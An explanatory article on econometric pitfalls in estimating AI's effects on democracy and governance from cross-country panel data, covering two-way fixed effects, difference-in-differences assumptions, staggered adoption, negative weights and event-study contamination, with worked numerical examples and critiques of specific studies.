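# Pitfalls in estimating AI's societal effects from cross-country panel data

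## What does a cross-country panel regression estimate, and when is the answer causal?

A cross-country panel regression relates changes in one national score to changes in another, using yearly figures for the same set of countries. Political scientists have long used it to study questions such as whether economic growth makes countries more democratic. Researchers now also use it to study artificial intelligence, often to ask whether AI has weakened democracy.

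The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, and reports that democracy for the average person had fallen back to its 1978 level. AI spread during the later part of this decline, so it is natural to ask whether it contributed. AI could help or harm democracy. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes it both as a tool of repression and as something activists use to organise and hold governments to account.

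Studies usually regress a democracy index (a score of how democratic each country is, often based on experts' judgements) on a score for AI in the same countries and years. Chehoudi, in *Artificial intelligence and democracy*, did this for 72 countries that had published national AI strategies between 2010 and 2023, and found that higher AI development was associated with lower democracy scores. Whether such an association is an effect of AI depends on facts outside the data.

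### The equation

The standard model is the two-way fixed effects regression, or TWFE:

Y_it = βX_it + α_i + γ_t + ε_it

The subscript i stands for a country and t for a year. Y_it is the outcome, here country i's democracy score in year t. X_it is the AI variable, which may be an indicator that is 0 until a country adopts a national AI strategy and 1 from then on, or a score that varies by degree. α_i is a constant for each country, such as Norway, that stays the same in every year. γ_t is a constant for each year, such as 2021, that is the same for every country. These two sets of constants are called "fixed effects", though they aren't effects of anything in particular. ε_it is everything else that moved the country's score that year, including measurement error in the score.

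The remaining term, β, is a single number for all countries and years. It is the change in democracy, in points, associated with one more unit of X after accounting for the constants. The software finds the values of β and the constants that minimize the sum of the squared remainders.

### Two countries, two years

When every country has data for every year, you can calculate β without estimating any constants, using a formula given in Kropko and Kubinec (2020), *Interpretation and identification of within-unit and cross-sectional variation in panel data models*. You adjust each score by subtracting that country's average over the years and that year's average over the countries, then adding back the overall average, because the two subtractions removed it twice. You adjust X the same way, multiply the adjusted score by the adjusted X for each country and year, add up the products, and divide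 by the sum of the squared adjusted X values.

Here is the smallest possible case, with invented numbers. Country A adopts an AI strategy in 2022 and country B never does.

| Country and year | Democracy score | Strategy (X) | Score after subtracting | X after subtracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 2020 | 70 | 0 | +1 | −0.25 |
| A, 2024 | 64 | 1 | −1 | +0.25 |
| B, 2020 | 50 | 0 | −1 | +0.25 |
| B, 2024 | 48 | 0 | +1 | −0.25 |

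For A in 2020, the country average is 67, the year average is 60 and the overall average is 58, so the adjusted score is 70 − 67 − 60 + 58 = 1. Multiplying adjusted X by the adjusted score gives −0.25 for each of the four observations, or −1 in total. The squared adjusted X values sum to 0.25, so β = −1 / 0.25 = −4.

A much shorter calculation gives the same number. A's score fell by 6 and B's fell by 2, and −6 − (−2) = −4. This is a difference-in-differences, the change in the country that adopted the strategy minus the change in the country that did not. The 20-point gap between A and B in 2020 does not affect β. If A had started at 90 and fallen to 84, β would still be −4.

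If X were an AI score instead of a switch, and it rose by 20 points in A and 10 in B, dividing the 4-point difference by A's 10 extra points would give β = −0.4 per point.

### From a difference to an effect

Calling −4 the effect of the strategy is a claim about what A's score would have been if it had never adopted one. Researchers usually state such claims in terms of potential outcomes. Each country has two in each year: the score it would have with the treatment (the cause under study, here the strategy) and the score it would have without it. The effect is the difference between them, but we can observe only one. For A in 2024, we observe a score of 64 with the strategy and don't know what the score would have been without it.

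Most studies of this kind aim to estimate the average effect on the treated (ATT). This is the average difference, among countries that adopted the treatment, between their actual outcome and the outcome they would have had without it. Because the ATT covers only adopters, a government without an AI strategy can't infer from the ATT for countries with one what effect to expect from adopting its own.

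It also matters whether the average is over places or people. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025) estimates how the 2014 expansion of Medicaid, the US public insurance programme, affected adult mortality in its first year. Counting every county equally, the estimated change was only 0.1 deaths per 100,000. Weighting counties by population gave a reduction of 2.6 (a rough estimate, with a standard error of 1.5). The first figure describes the average county and the second the average adult. Similarly, a democracy regression that counts India and Iceland equally describes the average country, whereas the 1978 comparison above describes the average person.

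Three assumptions turn the difference-in-differences into the ATT, and *MSE-Optimal Difference-in-Differences Estimator* (2026) lists all three as crucial.

The first is parallel trends: without the treatment, the adopters' average outcome would have changed by as much as the comparison countries' did. In the example, A would have lost 2 points, as B did, and stood at 68 in 2024. The actual 64 is 4 below that. Now suppose A had elected a president who was packing the courts, and that this would have cost A 6 points with or without AI. Then the strategy did nothing, and the −4 is entirely error. In general,

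difference-in-differences = ATT + (adopters' change without treatment − comparison countries' change without treatment)

and parallel trends is the assumption that the bracket is zero. Half of the bracket is unobservable, so the assumption is untestable, as Baker and colleagues say outright. It also depends on the scale. B's fall from 50 to 48 is a fall of 4 percent. If A would have lost 4 percent rather than 2 points, its score without the strategy would have been 67.2, and the effect is −3.2. Democracy indices have no natural unit that would settle which version is right.

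The second assumption, no anticipation, is that the treatment has no effect before it starts. Suppose A's government announced in 2019 that the police would get facial recognition under the coming strategy, and by 2020 some people had stopped going to protests. If that had already lowered A's score by a point, the 2020 score would have been 71 without the plan, and the true effect by 2024 is −5. Baker and colleagues propose dating the treatment from the announcement, which works if the researcher knows about the announcement and has data from before it.

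The third is no spillovers, meaning that one country's treatment doesn't affect other countries' outcomes. This is hard to believe for AI. If A's strategy paid for automated propaganda that reached B's voters and caused B's whole 2-point fall, then B's fall doesn't show how A would have changed without the strategy. A would have stayed at 70, so the true effect is −6, but the regression still gives −4.

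### What the constants remove, and what they leave

Researchers often justify TWFE by saying that it "controls for" differences between countries and for world events, which is partly true. A country constant removes anything about a country that stays the same throughout the data and adds the same amount to its score every year, such as its colonial history, its geography, or an unamended constitution. It does this even for things nobody has measured. A year constant does the same for anything that moves all countries' scores by the same amount in a given year.

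The parallel trends assumption allows for a good deal of self-selection. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (Callaway 2022) sets out the usual model, in which a unit's outcome without treatment is the sum of a unit constant, a year constant and a temporary shock. Under that model, parallel trends can still hold if governments adopt AI because their countries have always been rich and well run, or because they expect AI to do a lot for them. The assumption fails if governments adopt AI because of the temporary shocks, as when a government buys surveillance software in the year it starts losing control of unrest.

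So the constants don't remove anything that changes at different rates in different countries. In a large recent case, the United States' score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index fell by 24 percent within one year, and its rank fell from 20th to 51st of 179 countries. The University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches Western democracies with US decline unprecedented* describes the main development as a rapid concentration of powers in the presidency. The US constant can't remove this fall because it is the same number before and after, and the year constant can't because other countries didn't have the same fall that year. If the American AI score also rose faster than other countries' scores in the same period, β would include some of the fall.

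The year constant fully removes a world event only if the event changes the outcome by the same amount in every country. Imai and Kim (2020), in *On the Use of Two-Way Fixed Effects Regression Models for Causal Inference*, show that two-way fixed effects can adjust for unmeasured country traits and unmeasured world events at the same time only if effects are linear and additive. If a pandemic lowers the outcome by 1 point in countries with strong courts and 5 points in countries with weak courts, its effect is not additive. The year constant removes an amount in between from every country, and what remains is correlated with whatever else distinguishes countries with strong courts from those with weak ones.

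The constants can also remove too much of the variation in X. If an AI index rose by the same number of points in every country each year, X would be zero everywhere after the subtraction, and the regression could not estimate β. Real indices don't rise quite this uniformly, but TWFE can estimate AI's effects only from the part of the rise that differed across countries.

### Description, forecast or effect

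A researcher who has computed β can mean three different things by it.

As a description, β = −0.4 means that in these countries and years, countries whose AI scores rose faster than others' tended to lose more democracy. This reading requires little more than scores that measure what their names suggest, but the coefficient is still hard to describe accurately. Kropko and Kubinec studied democracy and income per head in six countries (Brazil, India, Mexico, Russia, Turkey and the United States) from 2000 to 2005. They subtracted each country's own average, fitted a line through the six countries separately for each year, and showed that the TWFE coefficient is a weighted average of the six slopes. The slope for 2000 was negative, meaning that countries closer to their own average income that year were further below their own average level of democracy. Kropko and Kubinec doubt that many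 researchers have this comparison in mind, and recommend using country constants or year constants but usually not both.

They have a point about description, but the recommendation causes a problem in studies of AI. If AI scores rose nearly everywhere over a period when democracy scores were falling on average, a regression with only country constants would give a negative β even if the two were unrelated.

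β could help forecast democracy scores from AI scores if the AI score comes before the outcome and the past pattern continues into the years being forecast. Researchers can test this by fitting the model on earlier years and comparing its predictions with the outcomes in later ones. TWFE is poorly suited to forecasting because its constant for 2028 can't be estimated until the 2028 scores are available. At best, it forecasts which countries will do better or worse than others.

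As a causal effect, β measures how democracy would change if someone changed only the amount of AI. A regression can predict democracy well without estimating this effect. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, point out that a past hospital stay may help predict which heart patients will die, but this doesn't mean that keeping patients out of hospital would save them. Similarly, a jump in government spending on AI surveillance might predict democratic decline well because leaders who plan to dismantle checks on their power buy such systems first. In that case, cancelling the contracts would do little to prevent the decline.

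Hernán and colleagues' main argument is that a causal answer needs causal knowledge from outside the data, which no measure of fit can replace. Researchers need this knowledge to choose control variables, for instance. In the paper's example, birth weight is related to both smoking in pregnancy and infant death, so an automatic procedure would adjust for it. But smoking lowers birth weight, and after the adjustment smoking looks beneficial for low-weight babies. A regression of democracy on AI that controls for press freedom runs a similar risk if AI surveillance frightens journalists, and the researcher could not detect the problem from the correlations alone.

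### More countries and more years

Real panels include dozens of countries that adopt AI at different times, so TWFE requires more assumptions than it does in a two-by-two comparison. Rüttenauer and Aksoy (2024), in *When Can We Use Two-Way Fixed-Effects (TWFE)*, list several conditions beyond parallel trends and no anticipation. Two of them look doubtful for AI. The first is that past treatment does not affect current outcomes (no carry-over), but a surveillance system installed in 2018 may do most of its damage in 2023. The second is that past outcomes do not affect current treatment (no feedback), which fails if governments turn to AI because their institutions have already weakened.

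The choice of comparison countries also matters more. These can be never-treated countries, which don't adopt at any point in the data, or not-yet-treated countries, which can serve as comparisons until they adopt. Chehoudi's 72 countries had all published an AI strategy by 2023, so estimating the effect of the strategies themselves from that sample would leave only not-yet-treated countries as comparisons, and fewer of them each year. TWFE also uses countries that have already adopted as comparisons, which can flip the sign of β when effects differ or grow over time. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, re-estimated 1,430 specifications from 116 economics papers with newer methods, and the sign changed in 12.0 to 14.9 percent of comparisons.

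With several years of data, researchers can replace the single β with an event study, a regression that estimates a separate difference between adopters and comparison countries for each year before and after adoption, usually relative to the last year before it. The differences after adoption show how the effect develops. Those before adoption should be close to zero, because the countries have not adopted anything yet. If A had already been losing a point a year relative to B since 2016, a further relative fall after 2022 would be weak evidence about the strategy.

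Freedman, Hollingsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Difference in Difference Studies With Staggered Treatment Adoption*, call this a partial test because parallel trends is about the years after adoption, and A and B could move together until 2021 and diverge in 2022 for reasons unrelated to AI. Newer estimators have the same problem. In Rüttenauer and Aksoy's simulations, they clearly outperformed TWFE when effects varied across groups and over time, but all of the methods were particularly sensitive to violations of parallel trends.

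## What have these regressions reported about AI and institutions?

Studies that use a democracy score as the outcome tend to report harm from AI, while studies of corruption or financial crime tend to report benefits. Two studies that followed countries over four or five years found links too small to distinguish from zero. These results need not contradict each other, since a government can answer tax queries quickly and still jail journalists. The studies also use very different designs, and some make much stronger claims than their designs support.

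### Studies that find harm to democracy

Chehoudi's abstract reports a negative TWFE coefficient for AI development but doesn't give its size, so readers of the abstract can't tell whether the loss is a fraction of a point or large enough to mean a change of regime. The abstract also doesn't name the AI measure.

Chehoudi writes that "higher AI development is associated with lower levels of democracy". The TWFE coefficient measures only changes within countries, but the wording suggests a comparison between countries. Read that way, the claim may well be false, because rich and long-standing democracies do much of the world's AI development.

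Chehoudi also suggests that countries with well-established parliamentary systems may manage AI's "negative impacts" better than presidential ones. Few countries switch between the two systems within 14 years, so the country constants absorb any direct difference between them. A TWFE study can still estimate whether the slope differs between the systems, say −0.1 per point of AI in parliamentary countries and −0.4 in presidential ones (invented numbers). But many parliamentary systems are in wealthy parts of Europe and many presidential ones are in Latin America and Africa, so a gap between the slopes could come from income or the strength of the courts. The phrase "well-established" adds to the problem, because a system that has lasted a long time has already proved hard to erode.

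Chu, Chang and Lin (2025), in *Why does AI hinder democratization?*, make the stronger claim that advances in AI and in information and communication technology (ICT) have hindered democracy in many countries over the past ten years. In their explanation, rulers and civil society groups can both use the technology, but it helps the side whose existing resources it complements better. Governments usually have large administrative datasets and activists usually don't, so the same tools add more to the government's power. They prove that, if this assumption holds, technical progress helps rulers in authoritarian and fragile democratic countries control civil society.

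The proof can't establish that the assumption holds in any particular country, so the causal claim rests on the statistical tests. The theory predicts that the damage should be concentrated where democracy is already fragile, which is more specific than a single average coefficient. But fragile democracies are also the most likely to decline for reasons unrelated to technology. Combining AI with ICT makes the result even harder to interpret, since smartphones or social media could account for much of it.

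Researchers who study the trade in surveillance AI found a similar pattern but interpreted it more cautiously. Writing in the Taipei Times (2024), they report suggestive evidence that autocracies and weak democracies that imported a lot of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest were less likely to become mature democracies than similar countries that imported little. They attribute both the imports and the erosion of institutions to a regime's pursuit of political control, rather than calling the pattern an effect of AI. These regimes also bought military technology and weakened electoral institutions, so even if this combination keeps them in power, it is hard to tell from the data how much the surveillance AI contributes.

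### One dataset, two signs

*Does Government AI Readiness Improve Good Governance?* (Zakharkina, 2025) reports both a large positive and a small negative association between AI readiness and governance, estimated from the same 388 observations of 97 countries from 2021 to 2024. It measures readiness with the Government AI Readiness Index, in which the consultancy Oxford Insights scores governments from 0 to 100 on conditions thought to help them use AI. It measures governance with the Chandler Good Government Index, which runs from 0 to 1. A readiness score ten points higher is associated with a governance score 0.039 higher in one model and 0.0085 lower in the two-way fixed effects (TWFE) model.

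A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Country L's readiness rises from 30 to 32 while its governance score stays at 0.40. Country H's readiness rises from 70 to 76 while its governance score falls from 0.80 to 0.79. Comparing the two countries' scores in either year correctly gives a positive slope of about 0.01 per point of readiness. Comparing their changes between the two years, also correctly, gives a slope of −0.0025, because H gained 4 more points of readiness than L and its governance score fell by 0.01 more.

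Zakharkina's positive figure comes from a random-effects model, which assumes that each country's lasting advantages are unrelated to its AI score. If that were true, differences between countries would carry useful information about AI's effect. The model therefore keeps some of those differences by subtracting only part of each country's average, here 84 percent, whereas TWFE subtracts all of it.

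The +0.039 is often going to be read as the difference between more and less AI-ready countries, but it is really a blend. Zakharkina's standard errors and sums of squares contain enough information to separate the parts, though the paper doesn't do so:

- About 97.5 percent of the variation in readiness consists of lasting differences between countries. The other 2.5 percent comes from countries moving around their own four-year averages, typically by about 2.5 points.
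- After the model has shrunk the lasting differences, the two sources end up with almost equal weight in the coefficient.
- The slope between countries must then be about +0.085 per ten points. The slope within countries, without year constants, is −0.009, and +0.039 lies roughly halfway between them.

The contrast between countries is about twice as large as the headline figure suggests. An obvious explanation that doesn't involve AI is that rich countries with capable civil services do well on both indices. The indices may also partly measure the same things.

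Zakharkina then ran a Hausman test, which checks whether the random-effects coefficient differs from the one with country constants by more than chance would explain. The difference was very large, so Zakharkina chose TWFE over the random-effects model. This was the right choice between the two, but the test only shows that countries' lasting traits are related to their readiness, not that the TWFE coefficient is causal.

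The negative coefficient is also uncertain. Its p-value, the probability of a coefficient at least this far from zero if there were no true link, is 0.071 with conventional standard errors. Those standard errors treat a country's errors in different years as unrelated, which is implausible for governance scores. When Zakharkina clustered the standard errors by country to allow for such a relation, the p-value rose to 0.198. In a model without year constants, clustering raised the p-value from 0.031 to 0.074, so the result was no longer significant at the usual 5 percent level.

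The clustered figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.021 to +0.004 for ten points of readiness. That interval is consistent with no association, a modest negative one or a very small positive one, but it excludes +0.039. Ten points is also about four times as much as a typical country's readiness moved in the data. Zakharkina sensibly advises policymakers not to rely on higher AI readiness alone to improve governance, but a reform that takes six years to work would have shown no effect in a four-year panel.

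### E-government scores and first AI strategies

In *Is a new world order taking shape in the age of AI?* (July 2026), Sadegh-Zadeh, Kello and colleagues found the same split with a different outcome measure. They mainly used the UN's E-Government Development Index, a 0–1 score that combines online services, telecommunications and human capital. In a 2023 cross-section of about 149 countries, those that scored ten points higher on the same Oxford Insights readiness index scored, on average, 0.06 to 0.08 higher on the UN index. A positive link remained after the researchers adjusted for income per head, population and region.

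They then looked at changes, using a panel for 2019–2023 with country and year fixed effects. They used each country's readiness in one year to predict its outcome in the next, with about 495 observations from 177 countries, and the coefficients were near zero. They also ran an event study of each country's first national AI strategy, covering up to three years before and after it, with countries without a strategy as the comparison. These estimates were also statistically indistinguishable from zero.

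The panel would have had trouble detecting an effect in any case. The UN publishes its e-government index every two years, and Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues fill the gaps with the latest score. They give the example of using readiness in 2022 to predict e-government in 2023, but the 2023 score is a copy of the 2022 score, so the outcome isn't measured after readiness. Between 2019 and 2023 the UN published new scores only in 2020 and 2022, so the recorded change in the other three years is always zero.

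The same problem undermines one of their checks. They tested whether readiness in 2023 "predicted" e-government in 2022, found nothing significant, and took this as a sign that outcomes don't affect readiness. But readiness didn't predict later outcomes either, so the panel provides little evidence about which direction is right.

Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues describe their results as associations, except in one sentence, which says that readiness "does not cause" better performance in the short term. A null result from these data is too weak to support that claim. They also write that a high e-government score is not evidence of democratic quality, and they point to China, which combines high readiness with pervasive state surveillance. Finally, they raise the possibility that strong institutions first produce AI and that AI later weakens them. If so, today's positive association across countries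 would be a poor guide to AI's later effects on institutions.

### Reported benefits

*Artificial Intelligence in the Shadow Economy* (2025) reports that AI reduces illicit financial flows, money that leaves a country unrecorded through activities such as tax evasion and laundering. The regression covers 85 countries from 2012 to 2023 and includes a constant for each country and each year. One more unit of AI adoption is associated with a reduction of about 2.5 percent in these flows (p = 0.006), and the reduction is larger where institutions are stronger.

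The 2.5 percent fall corresponds to a one-unit rise in the adoption index, but scores in the sample only run from 0.10 to 0.88. A rise of one standard deviation, 0.19, goes with a fall of about half a percent.

The paper also uses instrumental variables to address the possibility that governments adopt AI because they have a financial crime problem. An instrument is something that shifts AI adoption and affects the outcome only through adoption, so the researcher can use only the part of adoption that the instrument moves. One of the two instruments is whether a country has launched a national AI strategy. But the adoption index is itself built from AI research spending, startups and strategy adoption, so the instrument's strong correlation with adoption is partly by construction. The instrument also fails if governments publish AI strategies in the same years as they tighten financial regulation,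 which seems likely during a modernisation drive. Given these problems, it is not very reassuring that the estimate with instruments (−0.029) is close to the one without (−0.025).

*AI readiness and public governance in Africa* covers 53 countries from 2000 to 2024 and reports that a higher score on the Frontier Technologies Readiness Index improves control of corruption and infrastructure. It uses system GMM, a method that lets a country's current outcome depend on its previous one and uses earlier values of the variables as instruments for current ones. The earlier values must affect the current outcome only through the current values, which is a demanding requirement when the outcome changes as slowly as corruption. But a higher readiness score also went with more time needed to start a business, and the paper suggests that complex digital systems may create new bureaucratic hurdles.

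### A policy with a date

*Innovation Policies and Inventors' Productivity*, by Liu, Moshirian and colleagues, has the most careful design in this group, though it studies inventors rather than courts or elections. It estimates how a country's first national AI policy affects the people who file AI patents there, using about 1.57 million AI patent filings from 42 countries between 2006 and 2019.

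Two-way fixed effects (TWFE) regressions use earlier adopters as comparisons for later ones. To avoid this, the study uses a "stacked" difference-in-differences design. It builds a separate dataset for each group of adopters, compares them only with countries that have not yet adopted or never do, and then pools the datasets. The regression also includes a constant for each inventor, so the estimates come from changes in the same person's output.

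After a policy, the share of novel patents, meaning those with no closely similar patent filed in the same year, rose by 2.8 percentage points relative to the comparison countries. Patents per inventor fell by about 9 percent and a count that gives more weight to heavily cited patents fell by 37.5 percent, also relative to those countries, though output kept growing in both groups. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards riskier research whose benefits come late. In their estimates over a longer period, the number of patents in the top 1 percent by citations had overtaken that of the comparison group by the eighth year.

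That last result has little evidence behind it. The data end in 2019, so only countries that adopted in 2011, the year Liu and colleagues give for the United States, have an eighth year. The short-run results have better support. Liu and colleagues found little sign that trends diverged before adoption. Patents outside AI, which a general national slump would also have reduced, showed much smaller and statistically insignificant changes. When adoption years were assigned to countries at random, only about 3 percent of the runs produced a comparable fall. The results also hold without China, whose share of AI patent applications grew from almost nothing in the early 2000s to about half in 2019.

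Liu and colleagues claim an effect, and they argue that governments could not have timed their policies to coincide with an unforeseen slump. This makes one kind of self-selection unlikely, but early adopters may still have had mature AI industries that were about to grow more slowly than those of countries catching up.

### Years, scores and dates

| Study | Sample | AI measure and outcome | Method | Reported result | Causal position |
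|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chehoudi | 72 countries, 2010–2023 | AI development; democracy | TWFE | Negative | Reports an association, but also writes of AI's "impacts" |
| Chu and colleagues | Many countries, ten years | AI and ICT; democracy | Formal model and statistical tests | Negative | Claims an effect |
| Zakharkina | 97 countries, 2021–2024 | Readiness; governance | Random effects and TWFE | Positive; near zero within countries | Claims no reliable improvement |
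| Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues | About 177 countries, 2019–2023 (panel) | Readiness or first strategy; e-government | Cross-section, panel, event study | Positive; near zero over time | Declines to claim an effect |
| *Artificial Intelligence in the Shadow Economy* | 85 countries, 2012–2023 | Adoption index; illicit financial flows | Fixed effects, instruments | Lower flows | Claims an effect that depends on institutions |
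| *AI readiness and public governance in Africa* | 53 countries, 2000–2024 | Technology readiness; corruption control and others | System GMM | Mostly beneficial | Claims an effect |
| Liu and colleagues | 42 countries, 2006–2019 | First AI policy; patents | Stacked difference-in-differences | More novel patents, fewer in total | Claims an effect |

The panels are short, and even the longer ones cover few years of current AI use. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, and none of these panels runs past 2024. Extending a panel back to 2000 or 2010 adds years when few people or governments used anything like current AI, so a national "AI" score for those years mostly reflects general technical and economic development.

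Most of the AI variables are composite scores, so a ten-point rise doesn't correspond to any particular action. One country might gain ten points from faster broadband and another from a published strategy and a few new startups. The regression assigns the same β to both, so a government couldn't use the estimate to choose between them.

Only the studies of national strategies and policies examine a dated event, and even those dates are debatable. Liu and colleagues treat the United States as an adopter from 2011, when it launched the National Robotics Initiative, but its National AI R&D Strategic Plan came out in 2016. A researcher who dated adoption from 2016 would count 2011 to 2015 as untreated years and could use the United States in those years as a comparison for other adopters.

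## How can positive effects produce a negative coefficient?

When countries adopt a policy in different years, a TWFE regression uses early adopters as comparisons for later ones. If the policy's effect on the early adopters is still growing, the regression subtracts that growth from its estimate for the later adopters. The coefficient can then be negative even though the policy helped every country that adopted it, and even with perfect data and exactly parallel trends.

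This problem is likely to arise with national AI strategies. Governments published their first strategies in different years, which economists call staggered adoption, and the effects probably take time to develop. An online tax service, for example, may help more once people know about it.

### Two countries, three years

*Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, 2018) gives the smallest example. Country E adopts a strategy early, in year 2, and country L late, in year 3. The numbers are invented. Without a strategy, both countries would score 0 every year, so any score above zero is an effect of the strategy.

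| Country | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| L | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The three effects are 1 and 4 in E and 1 in L, so the average effect on the treated (ATT) is 2.

To find β, we adjust X (the strategy indicator) for the country and year averages as before. E has a strategy in 2/3 of the years and L in 1/3. None of the countries has one in year 1, half do in year 2, and all do in year 3. The average over all six observations is 1/2.

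| Country and year | Adjusted X | Weight | Effect | Weight × effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E, year 2 | 1 − 2/3 − 1/2 + 1/2 = 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E, year 3 | 1 − 2/3 − 1 + 1/2 = −1/6 | −1/2 | 4 | −2 |
| L, year 3 | 1 − 1/3 − 1 + 1/2 = 1/6 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

Each weight is the adjusted X divided by 1/3, the sum of the squared adjusted X values over all six observations. The three observations without a strategy have scores of zero, so they add nothing. The weighted scores sum to β = −0.5.

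E's large effect in year 3 counts negatively because the regression's constants predict a treatment level of 2/3 + 1 − 1/2 = 7/6 for E in that year. The actual level is 1, which is below the prediction, so the regression uses E as part of the comparison group in year 3.

The same β of −0.5 is the average of two difference-in-differences estimates. Between years 1 and 2, E adopts and L doesn't, so the estimate is (1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 1, which is correct. Between years 2 and 3, L adopts while E already has a strategy, so the estimate is (1 − 0) − (4 − 1) = −2. L gained 1 point, but E gained 3, and the regression treats E's gain as what L would have gained without a strategy. *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess, 2021) calls comparisons with already-treated units "forbidden comparisons".

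A forbidden comparison still gives the correct effect if effects stay the same over time. If E's effect were 4 in both years, the second estimate would be (1 − 0) − (4 − 4) = 1, the true effect in L. β would be 2.5, which is below the ATT of 3 but between the smallest and largest effects. Goodman-Bacon (2021), in *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing*, therefore requires both parallel trends and effects that are constant over time to interpret a TWFE estimate causally.

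The direction of the error depends on how the effects change over time. If the strategy harmed both countries, with effects of −1, −4 and −1, β would be +0.5, so a growing harm would look like a benefit. If the effect started at 4 in each country and faded to 1 in the next year, β would be 4 − 0.5 + 2 = 5.5, which is larger than any of the effects. Borusyak and colleagues found a similar overestimate in research on US tax rebates. A standard regression had given a large weight to the effect on households' spending in the first week after the payment, and negative weights to some later effects. Since most of the extra spending came within a month, this inflated the estimate. Their own estimate was about half as large.

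### Which effects get negative weights

De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille show that, under parallel trends, the expected β is always a weighted sum of the effects in the treated country-years. For a yes-or-no treatment, with data for every country in every year and every country counted equally, the weight for country i in year t is

w_it = (1 − D_i − D_t + D) / (the sum of the same expression over all treated country-years)

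D_i is the share of years in which country i has the treatment, D_t is the share of countries that have it in year t, and D is the share of all country-years with treatment. The weights add up to 1, but a weight is negative whenever D_i + D_t is greater than 1 + D. This is most likely in the last years of the panel for countries that adopted early, so the negative weights fall on long-run effects.

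When every country has adopted by the final year, D_t is 1 in that year, and the weight for that year is negative for every country treated for longer than average. A TWFE regression on Chehoudi's 72 countries would have this problem if it used AI strategies as the treatment, because all 72 had a strategy by 2023.

Free primary schooling in Africa is a real example of the same structure. In *Simple Diagnostics for Two-Way Fixed Effects*, Jakiela (2026) studied 18 countries that abolished primary school fees between 1994 and 2019, using data from 1981 to 2019. In the analysis of enrolment, 66 of the 277 treated country-years had negative weights. All 66 were in 2006 or later, and 44 were in the four countries that abolished fees in the 1990s.

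The TWFE estimates were increases of about 20 percentage points in enrolment (p = 0.01) and 7 points in completion (p = 0.13). Enrolment could respond as soon as fees disappeared, but completion had to respond slowly because only children who reach the last year of primary school can complete it. The completion estimate is therefore more exposed to the problem, and 7 points may be too low.

### What a country that never adopts changes

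With a third country, N, that never adopts and scores 0 in every year, the formula gives weights of 1/2 for E in year 2, 0 for E in year 3 and 1/2 for L in year 3, so β = 1. The sign is right, but the estimate is half the true average of 2 because the largest effect has no weight.

Goodman-Bacon's decomposition shows which comparisons produce the estimate. It splits β into every difference-in-differences between two groups in which one group's treatment changes and the other's doesn't. As Goodman-Bacon (2019), in *So You've Been Told to Do My Difference-in-Differences Thing*, points out, every unit is in the control group of some of these comparisons. In the example there are four:

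| Adopting country | Comparison country | Years compared | Estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | N | 1 with 2–3 | 2.5 | 1/3 |
| L | N | 1–2 with 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| E | L, before L adopts | 1 with 2 | 1 | 1/6 |
| L | E, after E has adopted | 2 with 3 | −2 | 1/6 |

The weighted average is 1, as before. The first three estimates are valid, and the last is the forbidden comparison.

The weights depend on the size of the groups and on how evenly the years divide into treated and untreated ones, so countries that adopt near the middle of the panel get the most weight. Suppose we add one earlier year, in which both countries scored 0, to the panel with only E and L. The weights change to 1, −1/3 and 1/3, and β moves from −0.5 to 0, even though nothing happened in that year. In a study of AI strategies, starting the data in 2010 rather than 2015 could change the estimate in the same way.

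*Partial Homogeneity in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) applies the decomposition to minimum-wage increases in US states. About 20 percent of the weight falls on forbidden comparisons, whose average estimate is −0.006. Comparisons of treated with untreated states have about 57 percent of the weight and an average of +0.006, and comparisons of earlier with later adopters have most of the rest, with an average of 0.001. These figures imply an overall coefficient of roughly 0.0025, less than half the treated-versus-untreated average. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in effects, because the comparisons cover different states and lengths of time since adoption.

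The weight on forbidden comparisons is only an upper limit on the total negative weight on the effects. In the example with N, the forbidden comparison has a weight of 1/6, yet none of the three effects has a negative weight, because the comparison of E with N adds back what the forbidden one subtracts. For this reason, De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2022), in their survey *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, recommend against using the decomposition to judge whether β is a proper average. Their own weights show this directly.

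### Why event studies have the problem too

The usual event-study regression only partly solves this problem. It allows effects to grow over time, but it still assumes that countries that adopted in different years have the same effect the same number of years after adoption.

Sun and Abraham showed in 2021 what the coefficients measure when this assumption fails, and the 2022 survey explains their result. For example, the coefficient for one year after adoption is the sum of two parts. The first is a weighted sum of different countries' effects one year after adoption, with weights that add up to 1, though some may be negative. The second is a weighted sum of the effects at all other distances from adoption, with weights that add up to 0 for each distance. This second part is contamination, and it disappears only if the effect at each distance is the same in every country.

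To see it, keep E, L and N, but let L's effect in its year of adoption be 3 instead of 1. N still scores 0 throughout, and trends are still exactly parallel. An event study that uses the year before adoption as its reference gives these results:

| Years since adoption | True average effect | Event-study coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 4.2 |

The regression has a single coefficient for the year of adoption, although the effect was 1 in E and 3 in L. The estimate is 2, and the constants and other coefficients absorb part of the mismatch. The error in the effect one year after adoption is small here, but the −0.8 is a serious problem because a researcher would read it as a sign that scores were already rising before adoption, and might throw out a valid design.

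Contamination can also cancel a real difference in trends, making the coefficients before adoption look flat. Flat coefficients are therefore weak support for an AI study if AI's effects probably differ between early and late adopters.

### Estimating each effect separately

Several newer methods avoid forbidden comparisons. The one by Callaway and Sant'Anna, which the 2022 survey describes, estimates a separate effect for each group of adopters in each year:

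1. Group the countries by the year in which they adopted.
2. For each group and each year from adoption onwards, calculate how much the group's average score has changed since the last year before adoption.
3. Subtract the change over the same years in the never-treated countries or, alternatively, in all the not-yet-treated ones.
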